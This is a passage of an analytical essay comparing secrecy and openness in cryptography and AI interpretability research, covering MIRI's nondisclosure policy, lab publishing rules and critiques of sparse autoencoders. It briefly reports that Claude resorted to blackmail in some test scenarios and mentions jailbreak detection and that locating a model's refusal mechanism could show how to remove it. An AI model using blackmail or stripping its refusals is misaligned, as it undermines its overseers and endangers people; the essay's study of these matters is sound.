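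Nobody has published a practical attack on AES since. The fastest general attack on AES with 128-bit keys, published in 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every key. The NSA could know a better one, but in 2003 the American government approved AES for top secret information, which would have been reckless if the agency thought other countries might find such an attack.

AES is one success, and the open field was already large and experienced when NIST held the competition. Under the same kind of public scrutiny, cryptographers missed a fatal flaw in another system, SIKE, for years, until 2022. SIKE was built on a new key-exchange method that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and it entered NIST's competition for ciphers that would resist quantum computers. Its secret is a particular kind of map from one elliptic curve to another. For two people to arrive at the same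 key, each must also publish what their secret map does to certain points.

In July 2022 NIST kept SIKE for a fourth round of study. Later that month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, at KU Leuven, published an attack that used the extra points to recover the secret. The attack broke the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core, with no quantum computer. It depends on a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997.

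Anyone could have read Kani's paper during the eleven years that cryptographers studied the method. Some researchers had suspected that the extra points were a weakness and had used them to break modified versions, but few people knew both the cryptography and the geometry well enough to connect them. This is the shared blind spot from the earlier calculation, and adding reviewers with the same training did little to remove it. Openness did limit the damage, since the attack appeared before NIST had adopted SIKE and other researchers confirmed and improved it within weeks.

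### The record of lead times

The known dates of discovery, without the deliberate weaknesses, are these:

| Discovery | Closed community | Open field | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | GCHQ, January 1970 | June 1976 | About 6 years |
| RSA | GCHQ, November 1973 | April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Key exchange | GCHQ, between autumn 1974 and August 1976 | November 1976 | 3 months to about 2 years |
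| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Weakness in SHA-0 | NSA, by April 1994 | 1997 or 1998 | At least 3 to 4 years |
| Weak checksum in Clipper | No known discovery | 1994 | None known |
| MD5 collisions with chosen beginnings | Flame's authors, by 2012 | 2007 | None known |
| Attack on Soliloquy | GCHQ, 2010 to 2013 | No known discovery before GCHQ published in 2014 | Cannot be calculated |

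The lead times in the table are weak evidence that the government's lead shrank from sixteen years to almost nothing. Only five of them are positive, and the four from the 1970s already range from a few months to sixteen years. The problems also differ in difficulty, and there would be no obvious trend if differential cryptanalysis were left out. A shorter lead would not be surprising, though, because the open field grew from a few dozen people in the 1970s to the hundreds who now attend a single annual conference.

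The table also cannot yet include long leads on recent discoveries, because a lead can be measured only after the open field makes the same discovery. As of 2026, a secret discovery from 2015 can be in the table only if its lead was eleven years or less, while one from 1974 could have had a lead of up to 52 years. Recent entries would therefore tend to show shorter leads even if the true lead had stayed the same for half a century.

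Agencies also choose what to reveal, and they hide methods they still use. GCHQ published the attack on Soliloquy, which ended its lead before open researchers could show how long they would have needed to find it. A back door would take less effort to use than a mathematical attack, so the NSA's effort to get Dual EC into products is only weak evidence that it could not defeat good encryption by mathematics alone.

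## What interpretability researchers publish and withhold, 2018 to 2026

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

AI researchers have mostly had to decide for themselves what to keep secret. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on the theory of making advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its research. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update* (2018) that MIRI would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit from doing so.

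MIRI paid little attention to neural networks and was looking for new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, so its work was not interpretability in the present sense. But one of Soares's reasons for withholding research came up again in arguments about interpretability, and he explained it with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the square root of something between 4 and 9 is something between 2 and 3. The bounds show how large an error could be but don't make any calculation faster, so publishing the method could hardly help anyone build more powerful AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning that can. Soares could not tell in advance which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble. He thought it might take a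 long time to find out, and preferred to wait before publishing.

He also thought secrecy would improve the research. MIRI's staff had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. The researcher in Joseph and Poznansky's model also tries more ideas when she can do so privately. The only evidence from MIRI is the staff's own impression, though, and MIRI could have kept early discussions private and still published the finished results.

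Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and assess recruits, get criticism from visitors and outside researchers, and raise money. Researchers elsewhere would also lose the use of MIRI's ideas. He called these drawbacks substantial but expected the policy to speed up MIRI's work overall. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported three new research staff since its 2017 fundraiser and predicted six to eight hires by the end of 2019. The policy was only months old by then, and MIRI had more money than before, so these figures are weak evidence of whether secrecy discouraged people from joining.

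According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the experiment was useful if only because it would generate "data for the community" about the consequences. The data were hard to interpret. In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the new research directions, and its leaders came to feel that their past alignment research had failed. By the time it published *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI was turning to policy and public outreach.

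Secrecy may have contributed to this failure, but the problem may also have been too hard, and MIRI had pursued alternatives to neural networks just as neural networks were coming to dominate the field. It also had no test of its ideas comparable to trying to break a cipher. MIRI released so little that outsiders cannot judge whether a critic would have spotted the trouble sooner.

### Open work on circuits

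While MIRI was withdrawing, public interpretability research was growing. In 2020 Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI began publishing *Circuits*, a series of articles in the online journal Distill. A circuit is a group of connected units in a neural network that together carry out a recognisable calculation. In an image-recognition network, for example, the team found a unit that responded to cars and traced it back to units that detected windows, wheels and car bodies. The connections were weighted towards windows at the top of the picture and wheels at the bottom. Google had already released the network, so any reader could check these findings by examining the same units.

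Olah then helped to found Anthropic, where he and his team moved on to language models. In 2022 they described induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If *A* was followed by *B* before, and *A* now appears again, the induction head makes *B* more likely:

*A B* … *A* → *B*

The model does this in two steps. One part labels each word with the word that came before it. A later part finds a word labelled with the current word and copies it. So if "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared in the text, the model predicts "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

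Anthropic published this work on its website and invited comments from outside researchers who had been studying induction heads. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the team, released a free software library for running similar experiments on open-weight models. Students and academics could then take up interpretability without joining a company, whereas MIRI's policy had made it difficult for outsiders to take up its research.

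Other researchers used the discovery to try to build better models. A group at Stanford was looking for a more efficient alternative to the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They tested their designs, H3 and Hyena, partly on tasks that induction heads perform. Neither design replaced the transformer, but people who worried about publishing interpretability research could now cite a case where it had influenced capabilities research, meaning work to make AI systems more powerful.

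### The 2023 exchange

In 2023 Soares argued that researchers should eventually stop publishing some interpretability work. He supported the research, thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if researchers ever understood models well enough to make them safe, they would find serious capability improvements first, and would have to start working in private before they found them. He wanted a network of people at different organisations who would share findings freely and promise not to use them to build more powerful AI. He thought it much more urgent to stop people publishing research that was openly about capabilities.

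Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, proposed deciding case by case how widely to share a finding, by comparing how much it would help people make AI safe with how much it would help them make AI more powerful. They recommended publishing a finding widely if it had little potential to advance capabilities, and first showing it only to a few trusted people and organisations if it had a lot. They also warned that a few decisions would account for most of the consequences, so an author who had published five minor results without harm should not assume that a major one would be safe.

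Hobbhahn and Chan thought that the benefits and dangers of interpretability would probably grow in proportion. This has an awkward implication for their test. Let *u* be how well researchers understand a model, and suppose that publishing brings a safety benefit of *au* and a harm of *bu*, where *a* and *b* are fixed. The net benefit is

*au* − *bu* = (*a* − *b*)*u*

On this assumption, better understanding raises the stakes but never changes whether publishing is a good idea, so researchers should publish either everything or nothing. The case-by-case test is useful only if *a* and *b* differ between findings and authors can tell when they do. Soares's plan to publish now and close later requires the harm to catch up with the benefit as the field advances. Both conditions could hold, but nobody could confirm either from the record up to 2023, because *u* was still close to zero.

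Some participants thought the question of whether to publish was mostly a distraction. Nanda said that the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish it, and that newcomers worried far too much about causing harm with a first project. Stephen Casper, another researcher, thought that if work was too risky to publish, it was often better not to do it. He added that many methods for making networks easier to interpret also make them perform worse, so publishing those methods would hardly speed up progress in capabilities. Another contributor put the threshold for danger very high. He thought safety would require researchers to understand a language model well enough to hand-write one as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that anyone who could do that could also build much more powerful systems.

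A pseudonymous commenter gave the most persuasive reply to Soares, arguing that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they overlook the tools that interpretability produces. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain, fix bugs and add features. People instead imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a small closed group might find and lose little by keeping secret. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their own models.

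The replications of Anthropic's emotion study support this view, since van der Ben and colleagues had to rebuild the procedure from a description. Shared tools matter less for theoretical insights. Ellis and Cocks, working in secret at GCHQ, needed little more than paper, and their mathematics was correct.

People also disagreed about what the relative sizes of the two fields implied. Far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so one side argued that a new paper would speed up interpretability far more. But all the capabilities researchers could read the same paper, and only a few of them would need to find a use for it. H3 and Hyena, for example, both came from a single laboratory. In 2023 the case for publishing was stronger, because interpretability needed people and hardly anyone had used its findings to build more powerful models, but it was harder to dismiss the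 argument that the field should start withholding work later.

### Rules at the large laboratories

Meanwhile, companies were becoming more secretive for other reasons. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that technology companies had spent a decade luring academics with high pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, leading companies began asking employees to keep their achievements secret, and in some cases to stop publishing papers. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that the industry was withholding key information about its models. These accounts concern AI in general, and interpretability teams may have had more freedom to publish than their colleagues.

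Google DeepMind has the most specific publication rules on public record. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several staff members before publishing. Former employees said the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals. Google DeepMind said its teams could still publish. Its interpretability team has continued to do so, and in 2025 it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a technique it had put considerable effort into.

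In its charter, which Axios quoted in 2018, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work remained unpublished. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, particularly for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. But another former employee recalled that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable AI until OpenAI disbanded it in 2024, had mostly been free to publish. These accounts can all be true, because they come from different teams and possibly different years.

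Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in AI. It seems to publish safety research by default. One senior researcher said in late 2023 that the company would publish safety work even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. Another said in 2025 that staff were generally very free to publish but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were anonymous, and as Anthropic employees they had some reason to present the company favourably. Their claims are plausible, because Anthropic has published unflattering findings about Claude, including that it would resort to blackmail in some test scenarios.

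None of the three companies seems to have published a rule specifically for interpretability. As of October 2026, there was also no well-documented public case of any of them suppressing an interpretability finding, but outsiders would rarely hear of such a decision unless an employee disclosed it.

### Four reasons for not publishing

The simplest reason not to publish is lack of time. Writing a paper that convinces outsiders may take a researcher weeks, even if her colleagues already accept the result, and she could spend those weeks on the next experiment. Many results are also small improvements that few outsiders would read about. These reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work, but nobody has measured how much. Soares also thought MIRI would make faster progress if it spent less effort explaining half-formed ideas.

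A company may also withhold research for commercial reasons. A better method for detecting a model's mistakes could help the company win business customers, who care about reliability. It might keep the method secret, or delay publication until rivals have less use for it, as Google DeepMind's embargo allows. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, which would endanger everyone, whichever supplier they chose. Companies might therefore be more willing to share research on catastrophic risks, unless the same method also solves everyday problems.

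Unflattering results can damage a company's reputation. Anthropic drew hostile press coverage when it disclosed the blackmail results, and some AI researchers thought it was being punished for its honesty. Former staff at Google DeepMind and OpenAI described similar pressures, though not specifically in interpretability.

The fourth reason for withholding is that some findings are dual-use, meaning they could help people do harm as well as good. Publishing a way to find the part of a model that makes it refuse dangerous requests may also show someone how to remove that part. Soares's worry about capabilities is also a concern about dual use. A company can honestly withhold a finding as dual-use and also gain commercially from keeping it secret, so an outsider who knows it was withheld still might not know why.

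The reasons matter because they distort the published record in different ways. Suppose that a company tries a new monitor in 20 settings and it works in 10 of them. If researchers leave out results only because they are busy, the published share of successes should still be about half. If the company publishes every success but only three of the ten failures, readers will see

10 / (10 + 3) ≈ 77%

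and will think that the monitor is much more reliable than it is. Either way, colleagues inside the company might know the true figure. In that case secrecy does little damage to the company's own work but misleads everyone who relies on its papers. A dual-use rule would distort the record differently, by removing the most powerful methods and making the field look weaker than it is.

### Counting papers

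In July 2026, Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on bioRxiv that is the broadest attempt to measure how much AI companies publish. They searched for research papers from 1998 to 2025 led by any of 317 AI "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies (52.4%) had led none. The study has not been peer reviewed.

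Publication was also concentrated. Sixteen companies accounted for 59.9% of the papers and 92% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received 39.4% of the citations. Only 24 companies had a paper that other researchers had cited more than 200 times. Of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025, the unicorns led about 950, or roughly one in a thousand. A company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017), so investors do not seem to reward publishing.

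Ioannidis had earlier coined the term "stealth research" for the practice of making technical claims without published evidence, and he criticized the blood-testing company Theranos for it before its founder was convicted of fraud. His concern clearly applies to a start-up that sells an untested medical product. But many of the 317 companies probably build applications on other people's models and do little research, so their silence doesn't mean they are hiding discoveries.

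The study is a poor measure of interpretability publishing because it counts papers and preprints, while Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work on its own websites. A long technical report with code and interactive figures may therefore not be counted, even though a short conference paper would be. Google DeepMind would not be among the start-ups because it belongs to a public company. The authors did not separate interpretability from other subjects, and they acknowledge that they would have missed research that companies circulated only internally or published without naming an affiliation.

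Herald Business reported that only eight researchers at OpenAI, which had about 4,500 employees, had written five or more of the papers. Eight out of 4,500 is not the share of OpenAI's scientists who publish, because the total includes salespeople, lawyers and engineers who maintain products. The five-paper threshold would also exclude someone who wrote three influential papers and a dozen web articles.

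*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the subject of this section. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or about one in eight. Such a count can show which topics researchers publish on but not what they withhold, because a company that publishes 30 interpretability results in a year might have produced 35 or 300.

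Employees could narrow that range, but they have so far said only that "much" safety work is unpublished, and most of them know mainly about their own teams. The quality of the unpublished work is just as uncertain. It is probably weaker than the published work if researchers mainly lacked time to write it up, but may be stronger if it was withheld mainly because of competition or danger. Historians could work out GCHQ's lead on public-key cryptography because the agency eventually released dated memos. Until AI companies release similar records, outsiders cannot calculate a lead time for interpretability or find out how many internal results later proved wrong.

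### A published finding about a closed model

Outsiders may be unable to repeat an experiment even when a company publishes the finding in detail. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.). Its main idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience. The brain does most of its processing unconsciously, but people can describe some of their thoughts, hold them in mind and reason with them. According to the theory, these thoughts have entered a shared system that makes them available to the rest of the brain.

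Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude with a technique they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. (A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly.) In a band of middle layers, they found a set of representations, which they called the J-space, that the model could report in words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the comparison for general readers.

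Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment and published their responses alongside the work. The experts included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who, according to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, helped develop the theory that inspired much of the research. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June, while the report was still changing, partly in response to them. They italicized the passages about findings that arrived after their first draft.

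This was error correction, and it happened before publication, while the researchers could still run new experiments. It resembles JASON's review of the plutonium pits, which also brought in distinguished outsiders while the work was under way. But Anthropic chose the commentators itself, and Dehaene and Naccache had a professional interest in the theory. That interest made them well qualified to judge whether the comparison with the brain was accurate, but perhaps less likely to question whether it was the right comparison.

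Anyone can read the method and try it on another model. *J-Space*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, explains the J-lens and reproduces a small example on an open model. A reproduction like this can show that the technique works outside Anthropic and expose mistakes in the mathematics. The article concludes that the research does not establish whether Claude has subjective experiences.

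Like the replications of the emotion study, it cannot confirm the finding about Claude. Outsiders would need Anthropic to give them access to Claude's activations to check whether the same band of layers stands out, whether the published examples are typical, and whether changing the representations has the effects that Gurnee and colleagues describe. Readers of the original *Circuits* articles, by contrast, could examine the network that Olah's team had studied.

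## Where the comparison with interpretability holds and where it fails

Interpretability partly resembles the closed fields, and the differences affect how easily researchers can find their mistakes. The table compares the three fields on five points.

| | Cryptography | Weapons science | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | A broken cipher, if its users hear about it | Full tests until 1992, partial tests since | Good for predictions about behaviour, poor for explanations |
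| Reviewers | Few outsiders in the 1970s, hundreds now | A rival laboratory and cleared advisers | Many outsiders, but closely connected |
| Access to the object | Anyone, once the cipher is public | Cleared people only | Anyone for open-weight models, staff only for closed ones |
| Incentive to admit error | Strong for a cipher's critics, weak for its owner | Weak when funding depends on the claim | Critics earn credit, companies risk embarrassment |
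| New researchers | First trained inside agencies, later in universities too | Hired from universities and trained inside | Open papers, free tools and training programmes |

### Ground truth

When the Castle Bravo bomb far exceeded its expected yield, its designers knew at once that they had made a mistake. Interpretability researchers rarely find out so clearly. Suppose one of them claims a direction in a model's activations represents deception. She can test whether activation along it rises when the model lies. But she usually also wants to claim that the model uses this direction to work out what to write, and no single outcome settles that. If activation sometimes stays low during a lie, she can treat the exception as noise or adjust the label.

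In other ways an interpretability researcher is better off than a weapons designer. She can record every activation, repeat a calculation exactly and change one number at a time. She can also practise on models deliberately trained to have a known property. Even so, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists checking explanations among the field's unsolved problems.

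Changing a model's activations can change its answer in the predicted way even when the explanation being tested is wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an example that Makelov and colleagues found in 2024. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a model's activations include two numbers, *c* and *d*. The first is 1 when the text is about Paris and −1 when it is about Tokyo, but no later part of the model uses it. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, though the answer would change if it were anything else. The model normally produces its answers in some other way.

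A researcher now looks for one direction that controls the answer, and settles on the diagonal between *c* and *d*. She takes a Paris text, which has the values (1, 0), removes the part that lies along the diagonal, and puts in the corresponding part from a Tokyo text:

(1, 0) − (½, ½) + (−½, −½) = (0, −1)

Because *d* is now −1, the answer switches to Tokyo. The edit works every time, even though neither number affects the model's ordinary answers. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake when a model has two routes to an answer. Disabling one may change nothing, so the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

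Researchers can reduce these risks by predicting what an edit will leave unchanged as well as what it will change. Anthropic reported that when it prevented Claude from using the J-space representations, the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. This combination is less likely to occur by accident than one changed answer, though it doesn't show that every detail of the explanation is right.

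A wrong explanation can therefore survive for years. The examples that suggested it will keep supporting it, a readable label is persuasive, and no obvious failure reveals the error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that appeared to predict social emotions. According to the paper, several interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters. The remote viewing evaluators faced a related problem, since they agreed that the results beat chance but disagreed about what that meant.

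### Sparse autoencoders

The best-documented case of error correction in interpretability concerns sparse autoencoders, which many researchers hoped would break a model's activations down into separate concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, then rewrites each activation *x* as a sum of a few of them:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

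Here the *d*s are the directions, usually called features, and nearly all the *z*s are zero. In the standard version, training minimises

(size of the error in *x*)² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

where a larger *λ* makes the autoencoder use fewer features. One recent dictionary has 73,728 features for activations that are lists of 2,304 numbers, with perhaps 160 features active at a time.

Nobody can label tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers automate the work. They give one language model the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and it writes a label, such as "legal terms". A second model then uses the label to predict which other texts will activate the feature. A high score on these predictions means that the label fits the feature, but not that the original model uses the feature for anything.

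In 2023, Anthropic's researchers compared a trained one-layer model with a random one, and the trained model scored clearly better. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol made the same comparison on much larger models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used open-weight Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the parameters with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, which destroyed everything the models had learned. They then trained autoencoders on the original and random versions, using 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

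With the largest model, the labels for the random versions scored about as well as those for the trained one. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model noise instead of words as a control, the scores fell almost to chance. The scoring could therefore detect a complete absence of structure, but not whether structure came from training. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models, which fits the earlier result from Anthropic, which had asked the right question but tested a model too small to reveal the problem.

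The likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words appear rarely, and a random network preserves some of this structure. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to label correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while features from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. The autoencoders had therefore found something extra in the trained models that the standard score did not reflect.

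Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the features were useful. The team had a large stake in the result, because its two main goals, according to an earlier progress update, were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's open-weight models. They had 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation, and 3,850 from different sources. The last group included jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) of types absent from the training examples.

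The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The score was the chance that a detector would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the validation set and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A single autoencoder feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on validation, but was noticeably worse on the unfamiliar examples. The team had expected the opposite, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

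The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with probes on the raw activations, these lost 0.002 on familiar test examples and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. If these losses are on the same scale as the earlier scores, the second raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about one in a thousand to one in twenty. Someone who tested only on familiar examples would have concluded that the autoencoder preserved nearly everything that mattered.

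The autoencoders' one success was revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by looking for question marks. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar clues before making the comparison, which also helped the linear probes. They concluded that sparse autoencoders were still useful for exploration but unlikely to transform the field, and the team made research on them a lower priority.

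### Results from 2026

Later work has cast more doubt on how researchers measure sparse autoencoders than on sparse autoencoders themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version of this test, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The features they recovered were mostly the most common ones.

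Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real models but kept parts of them random. The best of these handicapped versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. These figures seem damning, but the handicap was milder than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Since

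0.8² + 0.6² = 1

a direction at that limit could still have a similarity of 0.6 with something the autoencoder had learned. With 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so there was plenty of room to learn. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6, and for one design the share of variation explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Detection of concepts barely suffered. Some of the standard tests can therefore tell learned features from random ones, and others cannot. Korznikov and colleagues themselves describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

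In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures in SAEBench, the field's standard set of tests, which he had helped to create. Two were so poor that he advised against using them. At some settings, their scores fell as an autoencoder received more training. One had an average score of 0.094 at a common setting, but its scores varied so much between runs that a difference between two autoencoders would need to exceed 0.083 to be distinguishable from random variation. The best measure could reliably detect differences of less than 0.01. When Chanin compared four similar autoencoders from three random starting points, the top-scoring one was different each time on several of the measures, so some published improvements may have been due to chance.

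Lamsiyah and colleagues also report a comparison of two methods for getting a model to answer in a chosen language. Simple directions in the raw activations scored 84.5, while directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether secrecy would have prevented the corrections

Google DeepMind's staff would probably have run their experiment even if they could never publish it, because they had the model, the labelled data and a practical reason to want a good detector. Secrecy would have kept the result from everyone else, and might also have weakened its effect inside the company. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own results were disheartening but would not have been enough to make them change direction. They were also influenced by other groups' negative results on detecting concepts,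 steering models and removing knowledge from them.

Publication also let Smith and colleagues compare their results with a competitor's. Anthropic had found a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders in detecting biology-related misuse, using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues tried this too and gained little. They suggested that in their task the relevant information was already concentrated near the end of the prompt. If neither company had published, one would have believed that the method worked and the other that it did not, and neither would have known that their results differed.

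The Bristol test depended much more on openness. Heap and colleagues needed a published method, free software and models whose parameters they could replace. A company could have run the same test on its own models, and Anthropic had run a small version, but there is no public sign that any company repeated it on a larger model before the Bristol group did. Korznikov and colleagues worked without dedicated funding at institutions in Moscow, and trained each autoencoder in about 12 hours on a single processor. A closed American laboratory would have been very unlikely to give them access.

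The open field also helped to create the problem. Publication spread sparse autoencoders quickly, and many groups adopted the same scores. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. A closed laboratory that adopts a bad method because it is popular wastes only its own time. But the Bristol and DeepMind results came only about a year and a half after the first influential papers of 2023, while open cryptographers needed five years to break the knapsack system.

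### Incentives to admit error

In early 2025, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on detection tasks and found that the autoencoders had no consistent advantage. Their paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, remarked that there were "surprisingly few negative results" about the technique. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to do better, and they admitted in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that promising results had repeatedly misled them until they looked for a stronger method to compare against.

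This could have happened in a closed laboratory as easily as in an open one, but the two differ in what happens to the result afterwards. Kantamneni and colleagues published their negative result at a leading conference, where it earned them credit. Inside a company, a manager might have seen the same result only as evidence that the team had spent a year on the wrong thing. Smith and colleagues show that company researchers will sometimes publish against their own interests, but they did so in an informal post because they did not think the work suited a paper. If every release had needed several approvals, they might not have bothered to publish it.

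The weapons laboratories had a similar problem with the X-ray laser, because senior officials had promised so much that scientists could not easily correct them. No interpretability method has such political backing yet. The pressure not to correct claims could grow if a company starts citing its interpretability team's findings to assure regulators or customers that its models are safe.

### Reviewers and the models they can examine

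Most people who can criticise interpretability research seem to work outside the companies that make the leading models. Sharkey and colleagues' review of the field lists three of its 29 authors at Anthropic, two at Google DeepMind, and the rest at universities, nonprofits and smaller companies. The authors were not a random sample, so this is weak evidence of the true proportions, but no closed community described earlier had so many qualified critics outside it.

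These studies are less independent than their number suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* shares two of its five authors with the DeepMind study, and according to the Alignment Forum version of *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the project came out of a training programme mentored by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda also wrote one of the commentaries that Anthropic published with its J-space research, collected in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). He independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which is valuable, especially from a competitor's employee. But if a few well-known people supervise the students, review the papers and choose the methods, they may pass on the same blind spots. The Bristol group was useful partly because it was further from this circle.

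How well outsiders can check a claim also depends on the models available to them. Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. If the gap is still a matter of months, outsiders can soon get a model about as capable as the one a company studied. That helps them check claims about capable models in general, such as whether they all develop something like a J-space, but it doesn't help much with claims about Claude in particular, because two models can have the same abilities and different internal mechanisms.

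In practice, outsiders test on much older models than they need to. Korznikov and colleagues published in 2026 but used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, both released in 2024, and Hollowell's replication of the emotion study also used a 2024 model. Small models are cheap to run, and other researchers have already built tools for them. A lack of money and tools therefore limits outsiders more than the three-month lag does. This limit matters because the Bristol results show that a conclusion about a small model can fail in a larger one.

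### Where researchers come from

Newcomers can enter interpretability without first getting a job in it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that launched the technique, was written without a large company's resources behind it. Its acknowledgements list computing resources that CoreWeave had provided to the nonprofit EleutherAI, free use of OpenAI's models, advice from OpenAI staff, and grants from two charitable funders. One author, Hoagy Cunningham, had help from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. By May 2024 he was a co-author of Anthropic's paper on sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet.

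Open interpretability research trains researchers for companies and lets the companies see their work before hiring them. GCHQ did not have this advantage when it hired Clifford Cocks, who learned of the problem he solved only after he arrived. The weapons laboratories still have to teach new staff most of what they need to know. There seems to be no good count of how many interpretability researchers entered the field through open papers, free tools or training programmes, so it is hard to say how much a company would lose if everyone stopped publishing. It would probably notice little at first, because it could hire people who had already learned from the open literature, but it would face a shortage a few years later.

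The figures on movement from universities to companies cover AI as a whole. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, an essay on Schneier on Security that first appeared in *Nature*, cites a model based on nearly seven million papers. In that model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than researchers with average citations ten years into theirs. So companies attract young researchers who might otherwise have become their best outside critics. The open field loses less if those researchers can still publish after they move.

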